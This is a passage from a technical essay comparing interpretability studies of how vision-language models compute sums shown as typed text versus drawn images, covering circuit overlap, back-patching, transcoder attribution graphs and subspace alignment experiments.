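| Qwen2-7B-VL | Drawn | 67.6% | 3% | 81.9% |
| Pixtral-12B | Typed | 25.7% | 6% | 82.6% |
| Pixtral-12B | Drawn | 22.7% | 7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Typed | 99.0% | 2% | 80.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Drawn | 87.5% | 5% | 83.9% |

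The circuits for drawn arithmetic are smaller than those for the other image tasks, which needed 7% to 20% of the components. So arithmetic is one of the tasks where the method is most successful at isolating a circuit.

Pixtral-12B is poor evidence, though, because it gets about three quarters of the problems wrong in either form. Nikankin and colleagues require only that a model's accuracy be well above chance. They describe removing prompts that don't fit their template of positions, but not prompts that the model answers wrongly. Faithfulness can still be high in such a model because it depends on the scores of just two first digits. For "17 + 35", Pixtral might prefer "5" to "6" but prefer "4" to both, or it might start with "5" and get the next digit wrong. Its circuits are evidence of how it processes arithmetic problems, but only occasionally of how it solves them. Qwen2-7B-VL and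 Gemma-3-12B are much better evidence of how models add correctly.

Even for those two models, the circuits cover only the first digit of the answer. The experiments therefore don't show whether typed and drawn problems share more or fewer of the components that matter only for later digits, such as the 2 in 52.

### How much the circuits overlap

Nikankin and colleagues divide each circuit into three parts by position. The data part consists of components at the tokens that hold the problem, which are either typed characters or visual tokens. The query part is at the tokens of the question that follows. The generation part is at the final position, where the model produces its answer. They then measure the overlap between the typed and the drawn circuit for each part, with a quantity called intersection over union:

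$$IoU = \frac{\text{number of components in both circuits}}{\text{number of components in at least one circuit}}$$

If the generation part of each circuit has 100 components and the two circuits share 55 of them, they have 145 different components between them, and the IoU is 55 / 145 = 0.38. An IoU of 0.38 therefore sounds low, even though 55% of each circuit's components are shared.

Large circuits overlap to some extent by chance. To correct for this, Nikankin and colleagues draw random circuits of the same sizes, calculate their IoU as well, and normalise:

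$$NIoU = \frac{IoU - IoU_{\text{random}}}{1 - IoU_{\text{random}}}$$

If the random circuits had an IoU of 0.05, the score in the example would be (0.38 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 0.35. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means identical circuits. The score is calculated separately for attention heads and neurons, and the two results are averaged. Neurons far outnumber heads, so a single combined score would mostly reflect the neurons.

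Averaged over models and tasks, the normalised overlap was close to zero for the data parts, 12% for the query parts and 38% for the generation parts. Nikankin and colleagues report an overall average of 18%. The overlap for the generation parts, at the final position, varied by task, so the 38% average may not hold for arithmetic.

Little overlap is to be expected in the data parts, where the model receives visual tokens in one case and typed characters in the other. The low figure for the query parts is more surprising, since the question uses the same words in both versions. Gemma-3-12B was trained jointly on images and text and still developed separate circuits, so joint training doesn't seem to prevent the separation.

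These figures might exaggerate the separation for several reasons. One is that a component counts as shared only if it matters at the same position. If a head collects the numbers at the word "result" when the problem is typed and at the word "calculation" when it is drawn, the method counts it as two different components, even though it does the same job. This could have lowered the 12% figure for the query parts, but it can't explain the other two figures. Visual tokens have no natural counterparts among typed characters, so Nikankin and colleagues ignored position in the data parts, and the overlap was still close to zero. The generation part has only one position, so a mismatch in position can't affect its figure.

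The difference in size between the circuits is a more general problem. In Qwen2-7B-VL, the drawn arithmetic circuit is three times as large as the typed one. If the same holds for one part of the circuit, the IoU for that part can't exceed one third, even when every component of the smaller part also belongs to the larger one. The correction for chance doesn't help, because it still treats 1 as the attainable maximum. It's uncertain how much this matters at the final position, because the generation parts may be closer in size if the drawn circuits are larger only because there are more visual tokens.

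Averaging heads and neurons also hides how much of each is shared. An overall figure of 38% could come from 60% for heads and 16% for neurons, or the reverse. This matters for arithmetic because, in text-only models, attention heads mostly carry the numbers to the final position and MLP neurons do most of the adding. The first combination would mean that typed and drawn sums use many of the same heads to move the numbers but mostly different neurons to add them. The reverse would mean that they share many of the neurons that do the adding.

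The random circuits show how much overlap to expect between unrelated circuits, but one would also want to know how much to expect between two searches for the same circuit. Researchers could divide the typed problems into two halves, find a circuit for each half, and compare them. The 38% overlap between typed and drawn problems would be low if those two circuits overlapped by 90%, but fairly high if they overlapped by only 50%. It is quite possible that the two halves would produce substantially different circuits, because many components have similar scores and small differences between samples decide which ones reach the top 1%.

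### Exchanging parts of the circuits

Two circuits can do the same thing with different components. To test for this, Nikankin and colleagues swapped one part at a time between the circuit for text and the circuit for images, then measured faithfulness again.

Exchanging the query parts only changes which components the researchers leave alone while they overwrite the rest; no activations pass between images and text. For a typed problem, the researchers keep the data and generation components from the typed circuit, but at the question's tokens they keep the components that were important for drawn problems. If the model still prefers the right digit almost as strongly, those components can do the same work on typed problems as the ones they replaced.

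The researchers made the same exchange for drawn problems and averaged the two results. They scaled the average so that 1 is the faithfulness of the original circuit and 0 is the faithfulness when random components replace the exchanged part. To use invented figures, if faithfulness is 0.84 for the original circuit, 0.30 with random components and 0.79 with exchanged components, the score is (0.79 − 0.30) / (0.84 − 0.30) = 0.91. The comparison with random components shows whether the position matters. If random components worked as well as the original ones, a successful exchange would not be evidence that the exchanged components do the same work.

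In all five tasks, including arithmetic, swapping the query or generation parts had little effect. Swapping the data parts reduced faithfulness to the level of random components. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the two circuits process the question and produce the answer in equivalent ways but process the data differently. They infer that the model has some redundancy, with different components available for the same work, because the interchangeable parts overlap little.

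This fits what is known about text-only models. If a vision-language model also adds mainly at the final position, the adding happens in the interchangeable part of the circuit, and image and text processing differ before that point. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* reports that a model's internal representation of a task defined by text examples can be used to make the model perform that task on an image. The paper isn't about arithmetic, but its finding makes it more plausible that instructions such as "give the result" have a common form for both kinds of input.

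The inference to redundancy has a weakness, however. IoU counts every component equally, while faithfulness depends on how much each one contributes. In the earlier example, each circuit has 100 generation components, 55 of which belong to both. If those 55 contribute nine tenths of the effect, the circuits will be interchangeable even though the other 45 in each are different. The view in this section would then be half wrong, because images and text would use largely the same components for the same work at the final position and differ only in minor ones.

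The query parts are harder to explain in this way. With an overlap of 12%, two circuits of equal size share only about 21 of every 100 components in each circuit, and those 21 would have to do nearly all of the computation. A direct test would be to run the typed and drawn circuits with only the shared components at a given position, and then with only the unshared ones. If the drawn circuit's unshared components worked on typed problems, there would be real redundancy.

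The result for the data parts is less open to this objection, because the overlap and the exchange give the same result there. Nikankin and colleagues had to ignore positions here too, and let each exchanged component keep its activation at all data positions. The image encoders may also have already done some of the reading. So the test locates a difference in how the decoder processes visual tokens, but does not show whether that processing consists of recognising digits, working out which digit is in the tens place, or something else.

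### Moving image vectors to earlier layers

If the data positions cause the trouble with drawn problems, intervening there should improve accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues tried this, and the result supports their account in a different way than the circuit comparison does.

They first measured how similar the visual tokens are to the text tokens of the corresponding typed problem. For each visual token, they took the highest cosine similarity to any text token at the same layer, then averaged these values over the whole image. The average rose with depth in all three models, at different rates. By the time it is high, attention has already copied information from the visual tokens to later positions. They therefore suspect that visual tokens become text-like too late for the rest of the model to benefit.

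Their remedy, called back-patching, requires no training. The model processes a drawn problem once, and the researchers record the vectors of all the visual tokens at a late layer. The model then processes the same problem again, and the researchers replace the visual tokens' vectors at an earlier layer with the recorded ones. From that layer on, the question's tokens and the final position can draw on visual tokens that have already been through much of the network. The researchers tried many combinations of source and destination layers, moving the vectors of one, three or five neighbouring layers at a time, and reported the best combination for each model and task.

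Accuracy on the image versions rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. The gains were uneven. Pixtral-12B improved by 17.8 points at judging the mood of a scene, and Qwen2-7B-VL improved by 0.3 points at recalling facts. In Gemma-3-12B, arithmetic was one of the three tasks that gained most. Moving the vectors from layer 32 to layer 5 worked best for arithmetic, and the other two tasks also did best with very early destinations. Nikankin and colleagues point out that Gemma's visual tokens resemble text in most of the network but not in those first layers, so a benefit from moving vectors there would be expected under their explanation.

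They also tested the method on 3,000 questions about photographs from VQAv2, a standard dataset, and the three models improved by 3.2 to 4.6 points. When they applied back-patching repeatedly, accuracy fell after the first round in all but one combination of model and task, probably because the vectors became less and less like the early layers' normal inputs.

Choosing the best of several hundred settings tends to overstate the gain, since some settings will do well on a given set of problems by luck. The researchers also searched for good settings on VQAv2, so that result doesn't remove this concern. Choosing a setting on some problems and testing it on others would give a more reliable figure.

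Back-patching might work because it gives the visual tokens a text-like form earlier, or because it gives them extra processing by sending them through some of the layers twice. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the tokens of typed problems, which are already text, so any improvement would have to come from the extra processing. Back-patching helped the typed problems less than the image versions in roughly 79% of cases. The researchers take this as evidence that the benefit for images comes from the earlier text-like form.

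The control is weak for arithmetic. Qwen2-7B-VL and Gemma-3-12B already get nearly all typed problems right, so extra processing could raise their accuracy by one point at most, and almost any improvement on drawn problems would be larger. Typed digits also don't have to be recognized from an image. More layers may help the network tell whether a visual token contains part of a "3" or an "8", and a control with typed digits can't detect that benefit. Both explanations place the failure in drawn arithmetic at the data positions, but one attributes it to the format of the vectors and the other to incomplete recognition of the digits.

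The layers that worked best for Qwen2-7B-VL don't fit the format explanation very well. For arithmetic, the best setting moved vectors from layer 11 to layer 7 in a 28-layer decoder. Layer 11 is well before the late layers where visual tokens are supposed to become text-like, and moving the vectors back four layers seems more like giving the model a few extra layers to read them.

*Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports the opposite experiment, replacing visual tokens' late-layer vectors with their early-layer ones. In Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller relative of Qwen2-7B-VL, moving visual vectors from layers 2–4 to layers 25–27 barely changed the model's output, while doing the same with text tokens changed it drastically. In PaliGemma2-10B, moving early or middle visual vectors to later layers improved the results. The paper concludes that visual tokens are usable from early on, and that in Qwen2-VL-2B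 they hardly change as they pass through the decoder. If so, they would have no text-like form to reach too late.

The Qwen result is weaker evidence than it seems. By layer 25 the final position has probably collected what it needs from the image, so replacing the visual tokens there would make little difference whatever they contained. Replacing the text tokens could matter more if they include the final position, because that would discard the answer the model has been computing. The improvement in PaliGemma2-10B is harder to dismiss, because changing vectors that the model no longer used could not improve its output. It suggests that later layers in at least some models can use visual vectors without the changes that intermediate layers normally make to them. Neither result comes from drawn sums, in which the model has to read small characters exactly and keep them in order.

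## Second view: sums shown in images are partly computed with visual features

If visual tokens stay different from text through much of the decoder, a model might do some of the addition before it converts the digits in an image into text-like representations. Yang and colleagues argue that Gemma-3-4B does this. They traced how the model solves 1 + 2 from a picture and found visual features for "3" in its middle layers, although the picture contains no 3.

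Nikankin and colleagues couldn't have found this from their circuits, which don't include descriptions of what the heads and neurons respond to. Yang and colleagues try to name each feature, and their claim depends on how they decide which ones to call visual.

### Replacing each MLP with a transcoder

Yang and colleagues trained a separate transcoder to imitate each MLP layer of the decoder. Given the MLP's input x, it computes

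$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad TC(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The encoder weights W_enc determine what the feature responds to, and the decoder weights W_dec determine what it adds to the residual stream. The transcoders have about 164,000 features per layer, 64 times the number of entries in the residual stream (2,560). TopK keeps the 48 largest activations at each position and sets the rest to zero, so people have to interpret at most 48 features per layer at that position, compared with the MLP's 10,240 neurons.

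The training data consisted of 144,000 stretches of text, 144,000 captioned photographs, and 72,000 images with questions and answers. Training took about 60 hours on eight H100 processors. Transcoders trained on this mixture explained more of the MLPs' output than transcoders trained on text alone, and the gap was largest in the middle layers. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model combines visual and semantic information in those layers. However, they scored each set of transcoders on its own kind of data, so the MLPs' output on the mixture may just be easier to imitate.

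The researchers add the transcoder's error, MLP(x) − TC(x), to the graph as an error node. The graph then accounts for the MLP's whole output, but nobody can interpret the part that comes from error nodes.

### Building an attribution graph

The effect of one feature on another normally depends on the rest of the prompt, because attention patterns and normalisation change with the input. Yang and colleagues freeze these nonlinear parts at the values they have on the prompt they are tracing. The effects then add up, and each one is a simple product:

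$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here a is the activation of the source feature s, and w is the virtual weight, which is how much the input to the target t rises for each unit of that activation. The virtual weight depends on the direction that s writes to, the frozen layers in between, and the direction that t reads from.

Suppose the residual stream had only two entries. A feature for a drawn "2" writes (1, 0.5), a later feature for the number three reads along (0.2, 0.6), and nothing in between alters the vector. The virtual weight is then 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. With the answer token "3" as a third node, and invented values for the remaining numbers, the graph has these edges:

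| From | To | Activation × virtual weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn "2" | Number three | 3 × 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Number three | Answer "3" | 1.5 × 2 | 3.0 |
| Drawn "2" | Answer "3" | 3 × 0.4 | 1.2 |

The feature for three has no other input, so its activation is 1.5. The score of the answer "3" is 3.0 + 1.2 = 4.2. According to this graph, switching off the feature for three should lower the score by 3.0. Switching off the feature for the drawn "2" should lower it by the full 4.2, because the feature for three would also lose its input. Researchers can test these predictions by intervening on the features.

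Real graphs are far larger, so the researchers prune them. They keep enough nodes to account for 80% of the total influence on the output, and enough edges to account for 98%. This usually leaves fewer than 2,000 features. Computing the graph for a simple question about an image takes 20 minutes on one H100.

Interpreting the features takes much longer, about 20 H100-hours for a graph of roughly 1,000 features. Yang and colleagues search a collection of 28,000 images and 10,000 long texts for the examples that activate each feature most strongly. When a feature is active on a visual token rather than a word, they need to know which part of the picture the token stands for, so they compute a heat map of where the image encoder attended. They acknowledge that these maps sometimes miss the relevant region. They also add 20 to 100 images related to the picture they are tracing. For example, adding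 30 photographs of sea otters made the features in a sea otter graph much easier to interpret.

Finally, experts group the features by hand and add up the attributions between groups. This is normal for the method, and *Circuit Tracing* reports that no automated strategy was good enough. But it means that whether a feature counts as a visual "3" or a semantic "three" depends partly on human judgement.

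### The picture of 1 + 2

The model has to complete an equation shown in a picture. In the lower layers, the image activates features for numerals, including one for numbers between 0 and 5. In the middle layers, Yang and colleagues found visual features for the result, "3", which are also active in other contexts. They also report visual features for ranges of digits and for modular patterns (which depend on a number's remainder), and compare these with the features Anthropic found for typed sums.

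Some of the features for three are active on groups of three objects, which look nothing like the numeral. Another is active mainly on images of charts, and the heat maps show the encoder's attention roughly around the 3 on the axis. Yang and colleagues suggest that this feature may help the model reason about numbers in images.

The best argument for their view is that the model can't have read the 3 from the picture. If a feature for a visual "3" is active, some part of the model has already computed 3 from 1 and 2 and represented it in a form that the model also uses for images. In the same model, the researchers found that a picture of Mars activates features for rockets and space shuttles, though the picture contains neither. A sea otter strongly activates a feature for sea lions, probably because the animals look alike. So there is some precedent for visual features activating others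 that represent things not in the picture.

Yang and colleagues say that features responding to both a concept's appearance and its meaning emerge only around layer 20 of 34. A visual "3" feature in an earlier layer would mean that the model reaches the result before it has a fully shared form for images and text. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) provides some independent support for this late convergence. The study connected an image encoder to a language model with fixed weights. It then used sparse autoencoders, relatives of transcoders that reconstruct a layer's activations, to compare visual representations with the model's existing language features. The two aligned gradually and converged in the middle to later layers. Gemma 3's decoder was trained on images, though, so it could have learned to align them earlier.

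There is also causal evidence that visual features can determine an answer, although it comes from an experiment about planets rather than arithmetic. The researchers gave the model a picture of Mars and the prompt "This is the planet". They suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated visual features for Earth, found with a picture of Earth. Later features and the model's output both changed to concepts related to Earth. If visual features for numbers work the same way, replacing a visual "3" with a visual "4" should change the answer to a sum.

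### A hand with six fingers

The same method gave very different results for an error. Yang and colleagues showed the model a hand with six fingers and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is", and the model answered 5. Its score for "6" was no higher than its scores for unrelated digits such as 7 and 1. They couldn't find a feature for six, or for six objects, in the graph.

The researchers found a direct route from the image to features for five and then to the answer. A visual feature for a hand together with the number five appears to drive this route, without the model counting the fingers. Features for the number 2 were also active in the upper layers, which the researchers tentatively attribute to hands coming in pairs.

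They suspect that the encoder failed to represent the sixth finger strongly enough, because this graph, unlike the one for 1 + 2, contained no features for groups of objects. They also allow that the decoder may have ignored the visual evidence. The missing feature is weak evidence for either explanation, since the transcoder may never have learned one for six objects, or pruning may have removed it.

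The hand example helps in judging the sum because both graphs lead from an image to a number that the image doesn't show. In the hand example, the model reaches the wrong number by association. Its answer to the sum is right, but the model could still have linked the whole, familiar picture of "1 + 2" to 3, much as it links a hand to 5. A single sum with such small numbers isn't enough to tell whether the model is adding.

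### Computing the answer or representing it

In the paper's main text, the researchers write that the model "appears to compute partially within visual space". They describe the sum differently in the supplement, where they report a group of semantic features in the middle-upper layers that are active on mathematical operations, and hypothesise that these features perform the operation "in semantic space". They don't analyse that part of the circuit, and instead refer readers to Anthropic's work on typed sums.

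The two descriptions are compatible if the model uses both kinds of feature to compute the sum, but then it's important to know how much the visual ones contribute. The visual "3" could be a step in computing the answer, or it could be a by-product, with the semantic features doing the addition and the visual "3" becoming active because the model now represents three. Yang and colleagues list this problem among their limitations. They say that for tasks such as mathematical operations, it is difficult to distinguish features that mediate the computation from features that represent its output.

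If the visual "3" appeared in an earlier layer than every semantic feature for mathematical operations, it could not be their by-product, because a feature can't result from something in a later layer. But the "intermediate" and "middle-upper" layers may overlap, and the paper gives no exact layers for either group.

Its account of the sum also leaves out token positions, which would help relate it to the first view. Attention between Gemma 3's visual tokens runs both ways, so the tokens that hold the 1 and the 2 could in principle combine into a "3" within the image. This would differ from text-only models, which add mainly at the final position. If the visual "3" is active only at the final position, it would fit with Nikankin and colleagues' finding that the circuits for typed and drawn inputs are interchangeable there.

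It is also uncertain whether the features are specifically visual. According to the supplement, the feature for numbers between 0 and 5 may show that visual and semantic information converge in lower layers, at least for simple inputs like numerals. This would be an exception, for the inputs that matter here, to the claim that joint features appear only around layer 20. If drawn digits take on a form shared by images and text so early, the model could add them in that form. A feature whose strongest examples are all images may also respond to the typed word "three", but less strongly.

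*Circuit Tracing* explains why one would expect some intermediate features between the digits and the result. A feature's input is a weighted sum, so if attention stays the same, the contributions of the two digits simply add. Suppose a feature is active for both 1 + 2 and 2 + 1. Exchanging the second digits gives 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, and the feature's inputs for these two sums must add up to the same total as before:

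$$f(1{+}2) + f(2{+}1) = f(1{+}1) + f(2{+}2)$$

If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too, so the feature will also be active for 1 + 1 or 2 + 2. The model therefore can't get from separate digits to a feature for "the sum is 3" in one step. It needs intermediate features for particular combinations of digits, such as the one for 6 + 9 in Claude. Yang and colleagues mention no such features in their description of the sum. These features may be in the graph without a clear label, or the image encoder may have combined the digits before the decoder received them. Alternatively, the visual "3" may become active for small numerals in general and not be selective for sums of 3.

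### What would make the case stronger

The most direct test would be to repeat the planet experiment with sums. Researchers could take a picture of 1 + 2, suppress the features for the drawn 2, and activate those for a drawn 3. If the visual "3" in the middle layers is replaced by a visual "4", and the answer becomes 4, the drawn digits determine which visual feature is active. Researchers should then suppress the visual "3" alone. If the model still answers 3 with the same confidence, the feature is probably a by-product. If it no longer answers 3, they could restore the semantic features for operations and check whether these can still produce the answer.

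Two easier checks require no intervention. One is to give the model the typed sum 1 + 2 and see whether the same "3" feature is active. The other is to test many drawn sums, including 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and sums with larger results, such as 2 + 5, because the answer to 1 + 2 is also the next number after the two digits and the answer to 2 + 5 isn't.

The interventions should also be run on Gemma itself. Yang and colleagues ran theirs on a version with transcoders in place of MLPs, where a feature can have a larger effect than it does in the original, and inspected the changes in output qualitatively. Anthropic's researchers tested their graph for typed 36 + 59 on the actual model they were studying, where suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98.

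It would also help to know how much of the graph consists of error nodes, because the addition could be happening in those nodes, which nobody can interpret. *Circuit Tracing* calculates a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that runs from the input tokens through features alone. In an example from a small text-only model, the score was 0.37 with per-layer transcoders, the kind Yang and colleagues use, and 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later layers. Yang and colleagues give no such score for the picture of 1 + 2. They often saw many near-duplicate visual features in their graphs, and they suggest cross-layer transcoders as a remedy.

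However, cross-layer transcoders have a drawback for this question. They simplify a graph by merging steps that the model performs in successive layers, and *Circuit Tracing* warns that the merged version may not match the model's own mechanism. The dispute is about whether a visual "3" is an intermediate step, and merging could remove such a step from the graph.

### Later work with transcoders

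Yang and colleagues presented their paper in June 2026 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. The published supplement describes the sum the same way as the February preprint and adds no intervention experiment on it.

*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up. The researchers trained new transcoders on the same 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, using 40,960 features per layer and keeping the 64 strongest. On average, these transcoders left 4.9% of the variance in the MLPs' output unexplained. For captions of photographs, they used the transcoders to find the image patches most relevant to a word, removed those patches, and measured how much less likely the word became. The effects were larger and more stable than with sparse autoencoders.

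They also used arithmetic, but only as a control, pairing typed questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" with unrelated photographs. Removing the patches with the highest attributions barely changed the answer's probability, and the graphs had very few connections between the image and the answer. The method evidently doesn't find visual influence everywhere, which is reassuring. The control provides little evidence about drawn sums, where the numbers have to come from the image. It also doesn't show that typed sums make no use of "visual" features, because a feature that responds to pictures of three objects could also be active at a text token.

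Damianos and colleagues also looked for signs of hallucination in the graphs. They trained a classifier on five graph properties, such as how far apart the connected tokens are, to distinguish 100 hallucinated answers from 50 correct ones. It achieved an AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wrong answers like the one about the hand may therefore be detectable from their graphs, but only weakly.

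Other researchers may be able to repeat the analysis of 1 + 2 without training their own transcoders. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is a public collection of sparse autoencoders, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders for the Gemma 3 models. Anyone using it on images would first need to check how well its transcoders approximate the MLPs at visual tokens. *MedGemma Circuit Tools* provides transcoders for a medical variant of Gemma, but only for layers 17 and 29, so they can't be used to build a complete graph.

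All of these tools apply to the decoder. If Gemma's image encoder has already combined the drawn 1 and 2, a decoder graph will show the result arriving with the image but not how it was computed. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) applies transcoders to vision transformers, the type of network that Gemma 3 uses as its encoder, and splits each layer's output into contributions from the layers before it. Using this method to extend the graph for 1 + 2 back through the encoder could show whether the visual tokens carry two separate digits or already contain some trace of their sum.

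## Third view: images and text share one representation of number in different coordinates

Juan and colleagues studied how Gemma 4 12B represents the result of an addition problem before printing it. They found that the result lies along different directions in the residual stream for typed and drawn problems, but that numbers are arranged in nearly the same way relative to one another. The change in the representation that turns 52 into 71 in a typed problem usually has the same effect on a drawn problem after it is rotated and rescaled.

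Juan and colleagues tested this by editing the model's vectors and checking which number it printed, because common measures of similarity couldn't have shown it. Representational similarity analysis, for example, compares the distances between a model's vectors for different inputs. Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change those distances, so the score is the same whether or not text and images use the same directions. Two sets of vectors can also be similar without the model using what they have in common.

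### Four ways to reach 52

Both 17 + 35 and 91 − 39 equal 52, and each can be typed or drawn. This gives four conditions: typed addition, typed subtraction, drawn addition and drawn subtraction. All numbers and results lie between 0 and 99, which leaves 5,050 possible problems for each operation. Each picture shows an expression in black on a white square, always in the same font, size and position. When Juan and colleagues compared text with images, they used only problems that the model solved in both forms, so that misread digits wouldn't distort the comparison.

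They took the residual stream after layer 43 of 48, at the final position. The token there is part of the chat template and is the same for typed and drawn problems. A typed "+" or "=" has no counterpart in the text that accompanies a picture. Simple classifiers could read the result of a typed problem from about layer 35, but the representation of the result was most stable in layers 42 to 44.

### Learning which directions to swap

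Copying the whole vector from one problem to another would transfer everything in it, so Juan and colleagues looked for the part that represents the number. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as a form of activation patching in a transformed basis. DAS finds new axes for the vector and replaces only the coordinates along some of them.

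Let h_b be the vector from the problem the model is solving (the base) and h_d the vector from another problem (the donor). The edited vector is

$$h'_b = h_b + R\,(R^\top h_d - R^\top h_b)$$

The 22 columns of the matrix R are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Multiplying a vector by Rᵀ gives its coordinates along these columns, and multiplying the difference between the two sets of coordinates by R gives a vector with the original number of dimensions. The part of the base problem's vector that is perpendicular to all 22 columns stays the same.

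Training adjusts R while the model's own weights stay fixed. If the base answer is 52 and the donor answer is 71, gradient descent changes R to make "71" more probable after the swap. Juan and colleagues used up to 4,096 such pairs for each condition, and trained each R three times from different random starting points. They tried 16, 22 and 32 directions, and settled on 22 because it was the smallest number that kept at least 90% of the effect of 32 in every condition. (Later versions of DAS can learn this number during training, as *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) did with the language model Alpaca.)

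A swap counts as successful only if the model then writes the donor's complete answer. With directions learned in the same condition, 83.1% of swaps succeeded for typed addition, 86.2% for typed subtraction, 74.7% for drawn addition and 69.3% for drawn subtraction.

### Using text directions on images

If typed and drawn numbers lay along the same directions, an R learned on typed additions should also work on drawn ones. Juan and colleagues test this with what they call direct reuse, where the base and the donor are both drawn problems and only the directions come from text.

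Swaps succeed less often on drawn problems even with their own directions, so raw success rates would be misleading. Juan and colleagues use a normalised recovery instead:

$$\tau = \frac{A_{\text{reused}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

A_own is the success rate with directions learned in the condition under test, A_reused the rate with directions from another condition, and A_random the rate with random directions. With invented figures of 75%, 23% and 1%, the recovery is (23 − 1) / (75 − 1), or about 30%.

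Direct reuse recovered 53.2% on average between text and images when the operation stayed the same, and 77.3% between different operations in the same form. So switching between text and images makes a bigger difference than switching operations, though even typed addition and typed subtraction don't use exactly the same directions.

### Why a rotation can help

Suppose the residual stream had only two entries. For typed problems, the first entry is 0.1 times the result and the second is always 1. For drawn problems, the first entry is always 1 and the second is 0.07 times the result.

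| Answer | Typed | Drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | (5.2, 1) | (1, 3.64) |
| 71 | (7.1, 1) | (1, 4.97) |

A swap trained on typed problems would learn to replace the first entry. Reusing it directly on drawn problems would have no effect, because the first entry there is 1 for both answers.

The change from 52 to 71 in the typed version is (1.9, 0). Rotating it a quarter turn gives (0, 1.9), and multiplying by 0.7 gives (0, 1.33). Adding this to the drawn vector for 52 gives (1, 4.97), which is the drawn vector for 71. Without the scaling, the second entry would be 5.54 and the answer about 79. If the change weren't rotated, it would go into the first entry and the answer would still be 52.

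In Gemma, Juan and colleagues fit the rotation and the scale in 22 dimensions. They compute how the coordinates change from base to donor in typed problems (Δz_text) and in the same problems as pictures (Δz_image), and choose the rotation Q and the single scale α that minimise

$$\sum \left\| \Delta z_{\text{image}} - \alpha\, Q\, \Delta z_{\text{text}} \right\|^2$$

Q may also include a mirror reflection. They then apply the rotated and scaled change to problems that they didn't use for the fit.

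| Transfer | Direct reuse | Rotation | Rotation and scaling | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed to drawn addition | 30.3% | 53.1% | 79.1% | 88.9% |
| Typed to drawn subtraction | 53.4% | 81.1% | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| Drawn to typed addition | 59.9% | 70.4% | 95.0% | 100.1% |
| Drawn to typed subtraction | 69.2% | 82.8% | 93.2% | 97.0% |
| Average | 53.2% | 71.8% | 91.4% | 96.3% |

The best evidence for a shared geometry is the small gap between the last two columns. An unrestricted linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, which a rotation with a single scale can't do, yet it recovers only 5 points more on average. Typed to drawn addition, the case closest to the example of 17 + 35, had the lowest recovery under every method.

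The maps can also be chained, for example from typed addition to drawn addition and then to drawn subtraction. For transfers that change both the form and the operation, chained maps recovered 79.9% on average, compared with 80.7% for maps fitted directly. This suggests that the four conditions share one arrangement of numbers, since unrelated pairwise fits would be unlikely to combine so well.

Scaling without rotation recovered only 0.6%, but this doesn't by itself show that typed and drawn numbers lie along different directions. The swap formula depends on the space that the 22 directions span, not on the choice of axes within it. Two training runs on the same typed sums could therefore find the same space with different axes, and scaling alone would fail between them too. The evidence for different directions comes from direct reuse.

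The rotation maps coordinates in the text subspace to coordinates in an image subspace that DAS had already learned from drawn problems, so it also doesn't reveal where the drawn numbers are represented. Part of the rise from 53.2% to 91.4% therefore comes from using directions learned from images, although the change applied along them comes entirely from text.

### The difference in size

For addition, the fitted scale was 0.639 from text to images and 1.283 from images to text. If the two sets of changes matched perfectly, the second number would be 1 / 0.639 = 1.56. It is smaller because least-squares fits in both directions shrink their predictions when the match is noisy.

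One can separate the shrinkage from the real difference in size. Let s be the size of a typical change in drawn problems relative to typed ones, and c the closeness of the match after rotation, where 1 is perfect. Then

$$0.639 = c \times s, \qquad 1.283 = c / s$$

Dividing the first equation by the second gives s² = 0.498, so s is about 0.71. Multiplying them gives c² = 0.820, so c is about 0.91, close to the cosine similarity of 0.902 that Juan and colleagues measured for addition. They describe the changes in drawn problems as about 0.65 times as large as those in typed problems, but 0.71 is a better estimate. The scales for subtraction give 0.72.

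### Directions that affect the next digit

All four conditions end with the model about to print a digit, so typed and drawn problems with the answer 52 might look alike only because the model is about to print a "5" in both cases. To test this, Juan and colleagues divided the 22 directions into two groups.

The model scores each of the ten digits by comparing its final vector with a fixed vector for that digit. Adding the same amount to all ten scores doesn't change which digit wins, so only nine independent directions affect the choice. Juan and colleagues rotated the axes of the learned subspace so that nine of them, which they call the readout directions, contain all its overlap with these digit directions. The other 13, the latent directions, have no such overlap, so a change along them can affect a digit only if later layers convert it.

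Removing the digit directions from the subspace reduced the success rate of swaps to below 1% in all four conditions, while removing nine random directions left it between 34% and 79%. So these readout directions are essential for controlling the answer.

The latent directions still contain information about the number. Juan and colleagues fitted maps between the conditions using 80 of the 100 possible results, then used them to map the other 20 from one condition to another. The mapped result was closest to its correct counterpart among those 20 in 75.5% of cases, compared with 38.3% for random directions that also have no overlap with the digit scores, and 5% by chance. If the latent directions encoded only the last digit, the expected figure would be about 45%, because several of the 20 results would end in the same digit, so they must also contain some information about the tens digit.

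### The second digit is ready before the first appears

If the latent directions barely affect the digit the model is printing, they might hold information for later. Juan and colleagues tested this with pairs of answers that begin with the same digit, such as 52 and 57. They started with a base problem that has a different answer, such as 17 + 14 = 31. They then replaced its readout coordinates with those from a problem whose answer is 52, and its latent coordinates with those from a problem whose answer is 57.

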